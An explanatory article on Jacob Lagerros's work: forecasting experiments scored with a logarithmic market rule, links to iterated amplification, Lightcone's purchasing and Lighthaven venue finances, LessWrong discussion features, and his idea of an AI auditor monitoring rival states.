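The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 1, so exp(−C/b) Σ exp(x_i/b) = 1, and therefore

C = b ln Σ exp(x_i/b).

The price per share for a tiny additional purchase of i is the slope of C with respect to x_i. That slope equals exp(x_i/b) / Σ exp(x_j/b), which is p_i, so the market's prices are its probabilities.

For example, if b is $100 and no shares have been sold on a yes-or-no question, the price of each outcome is 50 cents. Anna raises "yes" to 80% by buying 138.63 "yes" shares for $91.63. Ben then lowers it to 60% by selling the market maker 98.08 "yes" shares for $69.31. He doesn't own any, so he will owe $98.08 if the answer is yes.

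| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's profit | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Ben's profit | −$28.77 | $69.31 |
| Total | $18.23 | −$22.31 |

The log score gives the same amounts. If the answer is yes, Anna's profit is 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) = $47.00. The totals depend only on the first and last forecasts, 50% and 60%, so the organiser pays for the overall improvement however many people contribute. The organiser can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, on this question.

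The equivalence only holds if people who make the forecast worse have to pay. One reader objected that participants in the experiment did not. If Anna never had to cover losses and believed "yes" was 60% likely, an honest forecast would earn her 0.6 × $18.23 = $10.94 on average, while claiming 99% would earn her 0.6 × $68.31 = $40.99. One of the organisers replied that the base fee and bonus worked because they trusted the participants and could exclude people from later rounds. They accepted that an open contest would need more protection, such as making new users build a good record before they could earn anything.

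Even with proper payments, this kind of scoring discourages cooperation, because forecasters who share a useful source help everyone else and so make the aggregate harder to beat. Several participants wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they did not discuss each other's ideas. The organisers considered showing a comment to a random half of the forecasters and paying its writer according to how much better that half did.

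### Objections

Another reader asked what forecasting added to ordinary hiring. A researcher with 100 questions could give ten to each of ten people and pay them for the quality of their work. Judging research is usually easier than doing it. An employer can also reward a clear explanation or a good argument that the employer is biased, whereas forecasters earn more only by predicting the employer's conclusions.

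The organisers answered that forecasters can see the current aggregate, learn from it and compete to improve it. Scores also make it possible to combine hundreds of contributions and admit people without credentials, whereas someone would have to read and compare hundreds of written reports. These advantages are plausible for very large sets of questions, but the organisers could not test them with only ten claims. They also did not compare the forecasters with hired researchers.

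Van Nostrand and the recruited forecasters may also have shared biases. People around effective altruism might, for instance, tend to reject conventional wisdom on the same topics. Forecasters could then predict her conclusions accurately without getting closer to the truth, and crowdworkers from outside that circle would look worse than they were. The reader who raised this possibility thought it probably explained only a small part of the result. One of the organisers replied that they were not claiming to have got much closer to the truth.

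Showing Van Nostrand the forecasters' sources creates a similar problem, because the evidence that shaped the forecasts also shaped her judgements. She reported that the material saved her between nothing and an hour per claim, so it may have mattered a good deal. Lagerros and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment on questions with known answers and without showing her the comments. They also considered asking forecasters for their own opinions alongside their predictions of hers. Someone who predicts her well but still disagrees may know something she doesn't, or may be stubbornly holding a mistaken view.

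The method could also work best on the least important questions. In an extreme example from Part 1, a crowd predicts a venture capitalist's decisions by always answering "no investment". The crowd is right 99 times out of 100, but the one investment it misses is worth more than everything else. Weighting claims by importance only helps if someone already knows which ones are important.

### Iterated amplification and Ought

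The organisers took the idea of combining prediction with random checks from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. A person answers hard questions with help from several AI assistants, for example by giving each one part of the problem. Developers then train a new assistant to predict the answers this team would give. The person uses copies of the new assistant to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The full team is slow, so it answers only a random sample of the questions, and the assistant has to predict well on all of them because any could be chosen.

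In the 2019 experiment, Van Nostrand played the person and the forecasters played the assistant. The experiment ran for only one cycle, so the results provide little evidence about whether errors would build up over many, one of the main worries about Christiano's proposal. Lagerros and colleagues said they had the more practical aim of finding a method that organisations could use within a few years.

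They mentioned Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate reasoning to people and machines, only as one of several groups testing the assumptions behind iterated amplification. In their acknowledgements, they credited the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund with funding the project. There is no evidence that Ought took part in this experiment or any other by Lagerros.

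Ought ran a similar contest in July 2020, *Amplify Rohin's prediction on AGI researchers*. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a prior for when most researchers working on artificial general intelligence would agree with safety concerns. Participants posted arguments and predicted what Shah would think after reading them. Ought offered one prize for the best prediction and another for a comment that changed Shah's mind, with the winner of the second drawn at random in proportion to each comment's influence. The second prize gave people a reason to share what they knew, which the 2019 scoring had not done.

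### Cheap machine forecasts

AI could now do most of the forecasters' work. Metaculus's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026, but Van Nostrand's 19 volunteers were a mixed group, so ordinary forecasters are a fairer comparison. In the site's spring 2026 cup, a bot built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle of that group.

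ForecastBench also compares AI with people. According to Epoch AI, it only uses questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and was already more accurate than the general public. In a straight-line projection made at the time, AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

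The makers of the 15 best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question to run them. If Van Nostrand's time were worth $50 an hour, an illustrative figure, 45 minutes of it would cost $37.50, and the 2019 crowd would cost $45 per claim. A bot at $1.40 per question would cost less than 4% as much as her time. Even if it provided only half the crowd's value, its benefit-cost ratio would be about 12, compared with 0.72 for the crowd.

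That calculation assumes that skill at forecasting events carries over to predicting one person's judgements, which these tournaments don't test. Cheap AI also strengthens the objection about hiring. A system that can predict what Van Nostrand would conclude about French wages can probably research them itself, so her judgement would mainly be useful for checking its work.

Checking would then take the most time. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 claims and Van Nostrand checks eight at random, finding no serious mistakes. At 95% confidence, this only shows that the system is seriously wrong on fewer than about 31% of the claims. Lowering that limit to 3% would take around 100 checks without a serious mistake, or 75 hours of her time at 45 minutes each.

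## Lightcone, LessWrong, Lighthaven and later work

After the forecasting experiments, Lagerros went to work on LessWrong. In December 2020 and January 2021, he helped run the forum's annual review, in which users reassess posts from an earlier year. In one post, he polled readers on how likely 26 claims from the review were to be true.

These posts and most of the later ones now appear on LessWrong under the name Bird Concept. The account is almost certainly Lagerros's. A commenter on one of its posts about working at Lightcone, who had seen the author's work there, addresses the author as "Jacob".

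### How the LessWrong team became Lightcone

Oliver Habryka, who had recommended Lagerros's 2019 grant, announced on 1 October 2021 that the LessWrong team was now called Lightcone Infrastructure. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) describes Lightcone as the forum's parent organisation, with a mission to build infrastructure for people helping humanity's long-term future. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. With the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it built software that helps groups of donors and advisers divide up grants, and in 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

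Entrepreneurs First, a company that backs new start-ups, says in a short profile that Lagerros "cofounded Lightcone". This profile is the only source for that title. The description may be fair, since he was on the team when it was renamed Lightcone, but Habryka had already been running LessWrong for about four years by then. In his own posts, Lagerros describes buying equipment, setting up a retreat venue, building a LessWrong feature and hosting discussions.

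### Buying things quickly

In *How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast* (2022), Lagerros gave 21 tips for beating a supplier's advertised delivery time. The main idea is that a quote like "six weeks" includes the time the supplier needs to finish other customers' orders, make the item, and ship it. A buyer who asks how long each step takes can try to shorten the slowest one. Customer service staff often can't answer, so Lagerros would ask for an account manager or a factory supervisor.

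A buyer can sometimes skip the queue by using a less busy branch or paying a rush fee, even if the supplier's website doesn't mention one. To speed up production, the buyer can offer to pay for overtime or extra workers. If the factory is waiting for a component, the buyer can ask the same questions about that component.

Another method is to ask the workshop to make the item individually instead of in a batch. If a workshop spends three days making ten table tops and three more making ten sets of legs before it assembles anything, the first table takes about a week. Making one table from start to finish might take a day. When Lagerros was planning to order a steel fence, he found that the local ironworker who ran the workshop was open to working this way and occasionally did.

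| Item | Quoted time | Actual time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sofas | 5 days to 3 weeks | 2 days | Collected them in a rented truck |
| 10 custom beds from Japan | 2 to 3 months | 1 week | Took units meant for another customer |
| Custom bookcase | 5 weeks | 1 week | Bought one left over from an earlier order |
| 1,000 square feet of hardwood flooring | 2 weeks | 3 days | Not explained |

The sofas were in Los Angeles, about 12 hours from San Francisco by truck, so Lagerros reasoned that any longer delivery time must include steps that saved money rather than time. The beds were already in a San Francisco warehouse, part of a large order another client had placed four months earlier. The seller could give some to Lightcone and replace them later because the other client was in less of a hurry.

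Lagerros chose which successes to report, so they don't show how often the methods work. One reader objected that most of the methods slow down other people's orders. That is true of rush fees, but collecting the sofas and buying a leftover bookcase delayed nobody. A reader who had worked in manufacturing found the general approach realistic, since parts spend most of a factory's lead time waiting for the next step. Some manufacturers employ people to push urgent orders through.

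Speed can also be useful when a purchase fails. Lagerros explained in a comment that the beds were for a retreat venue and would have changed the team's plans for the space if they had worked. The team apparently found out within weeks, rather than months, that they didn't work.

### From free offices to a paid venue

Lightcone's first physical project was the Lightcone Offices, an office space in downtown Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes. Lightcone paid for the rooms. When it announced in March 2023 that the offices would close, it offered to help people rent their rooms directly, at $1,000 to $6,000 a month, if they wanted to stay.

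The team had come to doubt whether the community the offices supported was doing more good than harm. Habryka still had this doubt a year and a half later, when he wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that the negative effects of Lightcone's wider social circle were probably about as large as the positive ones. Money was also tighter, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been one of Lightcone's main funders, had collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone later returned about half of what it had received from the fund and spent another 15% on legal fees.

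Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, about a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent it $20 million: $16.5 million for the purchase and $3.5 million for renovation. The renovation cost about $6 million in total, partly because Habryka found more mould and water damage than he expected. Lagerros's post about fast purchases came out about six weeks before the sale closed. He doesn't name the retreat venue he was working on, so his part in Lighthaven is unclear.

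Lighthaven opened for general bookings in September 2023, with seven buildings and about 30,000 square feet of indoor and outdoor space. Habryka wanted it to encourage private conversations among two to six people. In an ordinary conference hallway, a conversation can grow to 20 people, most of whom just listen. Lighthaven has many small nooks that seat at most about eight, so larger groups split up. Habryka took much of the design from the architect Christopher Alexander, co-author of *A Pattern Language*. Conference attendees surveyed about the venue rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, but the ratings don't show whether they did better work there.

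### How Lighthaven charges

When Lighthaven opened, Lightcone charged roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, with discounts for projects it thought were good for the world. In 2024, it instead asked many organisations it already knew for the most they would pay, estimated what the event would cost Lightcone, and charged the midpoint between the two amounts.

Charging gives organisers a reason to consider whether an event is worth its cost, which people in a free office do not have to do. It also gives Lightcone some evidence of how much its users value the space. However, under the midpoint rule, organisers save 50 cents for every dollar by which they understate their limit. In the example, an organiser who understates their limit as $30,000 pays only $25,000. As with the forecasting bonuses of 2019, the method relies on Lightcone trusting the people involved.

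On average, organisers valued their events at twice Lightcone's cost. The average price was therefore 1.5 times the cost, which makes the value about 1.33 times what Lightcone received. If the same ratio held for Lighthaven's entire 2025 revenue of $3.2 million, its clients got about $4.3 million of value from a venue that cost $3.6 million to run. If organisers understated their limits, the true value was higher. But many clients are charities spending donors' money, so this value benefits the world only if their events do.

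### Lighthaven's finances

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest due | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |

Habryka had predicted that Lighthaven would break even in 2025, with revenue of $2.6 million and running costs of $1.6 million. Revenue was $600,000 higher than he predicted, but running costs were $1 million higher. About $300,000 of the costs was property tax, which Lightcone hopes to get back through an exemption. If it does, the shortfall would be about $100,000.

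The venue also depended heavily on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which booked space for five months of 2025 and provided about $1.2 million of the revenue. MATS was moving to its own building, but it paid less per day than most clients, so Lighthaven could eventually earn more without it. Lighthaven projected revenue of $3.5 million for 2026, though in June it still had few bookings for the autumn.

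If the venue failed, selling it might not repay the loan. Habryka guessed that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would pay about $15 million, because most of the renovations would be useless to them.

Lightcone as a whole depends much more on donations. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million in donations: $400,000 on Lighthaven's shortfall, $1 million on an interest payment it had postponed from 2024, and $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects. It said it needed about $2 million for 2026 and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised in June 2026, just above that minimum.

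### Dialogues and polls on LessWrong

In autumn 2023, Lagerros worked on ways to get LessWrong users to discuss their disagreements. The site had a dialogue format in which two or more people take turns writing and publish the result as a post. Lagerros helped publish several dialogues, including one between Holly Elmore and Rob Miles on whether and how to campaign for AI safety, and one on a plan for uploading human minds to computers.

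Lagerros announced dialogue matching on 16 November. Users ticked the names of people they wanted to have a dialogue with, and the site told them only if the interest was mutual, so nobody had to risk an awkward refusal.

Five days later, Lagerros helped post a poll on which questions about OpenAI were worth discussing. The company's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and there was too much speculation to follow. In December he opened a thread asking how people felt about LessWrong, and it received more than 280 comments. Such threads mostly attract people who still use the site and have strong opinions about it, so they are better for finding specific complaints than for measuring user satisfaction.

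### Improving arguments about AI

Lagerros made a more ambitious proposal in June 2024, in a post called "Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse". He wanted LessWrong users to reply to bad arguments about AI on Twitter with good ones, and to use Community Notes, which lets users attach context to misleading posts.

His replies to critics appear in *All of Bird Concept's Comments + Replies*. Michaël Trazzi thought that few people could write sensible arguments. Lagerros disagreed, saying that the bad arguments were often easy to rebut and that plenty of people on LessWrong could do it. Trazzi explained that the shortage was of people who could both argue sensibly and reach a large audience. He estimated that 100 people each spending ten minutes a day on replies would use about 16 hours of productive time and might add ten comments to a viral post that already had 100.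 He thought many readers would probably be too polarised to be persuaded, but that the idea was still worth trying.

Nate Showell was more worried that Twitter might damage the thinking habits of the people who joined in. Lagerros replied that many LessWrong readers were on Twitter anyway and had few other ways of contributing to AI safety. This doesn't fully answer Showell, because people who already use Twitter may still think less clearly if they start arguing there every day.

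Lagerros suggested an experiment in which 30 people would each write ten comments and like ten others, but only if the other 29 also agreed. This resembles dialogue matching, where nobody commits until others do. At least three people said they would join. Even if all 30 had taken part, 300 comments would probably have been too few to show an effect on public debate, though participants could have seen whether their replies got attention.

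### AI as a referee between rivals

In January 2024, Lagerros asked on LessWrong what it would look like for AI to significantly improve human coordination before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The question got only two comments, but he offered a possible answer in another discussion. He argued that if AI makes intellectual work cheap, it becomes possible to watch almost everything. He found this "terrifying" for ordinary life but thought it might help in an arms race. Two rivals could make an agreement, check the design of an AI auditor, and then let it monitor them both.

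Each side would worry that the auditor might leak its secrets. A user called mako yass suggested restricting the auditor to one message an hour, reporting either that all was well or that something was wrong. The rivals would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the auditor. Cryptography can prove that a computer ran a particular program correctly without revealing the data, but mako yass estimated that this made programs 10,000 times slower, or perhaps 1,000 times with newer methods.

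Lagerros thought this might be feasible in important cases. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has finished training has a lot of spare capacity. But a proof that the auditor ran correctly doesn't show that its inputs were accurate, because a cheating government could feed it false records. In mako yass's view, the real world is too complex for even a powerful state to fake convincingly. That may be true for video of a whole site, but it doesn't help if a government trains an AI system at a different site that is hidden from the auditor.

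### Forecasts and companies

Lagerros largely agreed with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that AI as capable as people was plausible by 2027. Lagerros used something like this scenario in his own planning. But he strongly disliked how Aschenbrenner made the case, which he thought relied on the idea that a small circle of very smart people already knew the truth and that believers could get rich. Joseph Miller objected that these were factual claims and that Lagerros should say which were wrong. Lagerros replied that a true statement can still be a bad answer, as when someone asks a trading firm about a worrying detail in its finances and is told how clever its engineers are.

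He also thought it more than 50% likely that a sudden alarm about AI would lead to rapid upheaval, as at the start of the Covid pandemic. He wrote "It is January 2020," apparently in response to OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced in December 2024. Mitchell Porter pointed out that half the world was in lockdown by April 2020 and asked whether AI would dominate human affairs so soon. Lagerros said he didn't expect it that quickly. The comparison would be hard to score as a forecast because he did not give a date or define what would count as upheaval.

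Lagerros thought in hindsight that giving OpenAI's jobs so much publicity had been a mistake. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had recommended them, and people were already arguing about the recommendations when OpenAI still seemed to be making good commitments on governance.

He was also sceptical that AI would make large companies unbeatable. L Rudolf L had argued that start-ups would lose once money could buy superhuman labour in any field. Lagerros replied that big companies already have far more money and talent than start-ups but don't reliably beat them. His favourite example was Google, which invented the transformer and owned DeepMind, its own data centres and its own chips, though he admitted that Google might still prove him wrong. Rudolf answered that AI would remove the things that hold big companies back, such as bureaucracy and the difficulty of hiring well. Google could then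 copy any successful software start-up almost at once and sell the result to its existing customers. Lagerros's evidence comes from companies run by people, so it doesn't show what would happen when AI does most of the work.

### After Lightcone

In 2025 Lagerros founded and became chief executive of Ulyssean, a start-up that makes software and hardware for critical operations in AI data centres, according to a profile by Entrepreneurs First. The same profile says that he advised on AI security at the White House, the National Security Council and BIS, presumably the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls on AI chips. The profile gives no dates or details of this advice and doesn't name any of Ulyssean's products or customers.

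All of this comes from one profile, which reads like promotional material. It describes Lightcone as "a leading AI research non-profit", which is odd for an organisation known mainly for a forum and an event venue. Lagerros may also have received a 2024 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for flexHEG, proposed hardware that could enforce or verify rules on AI chips, but this is unconfirmed. Such hardware would suit his idea of an auditor that rivals can trust, since it could check what the chips were doing.
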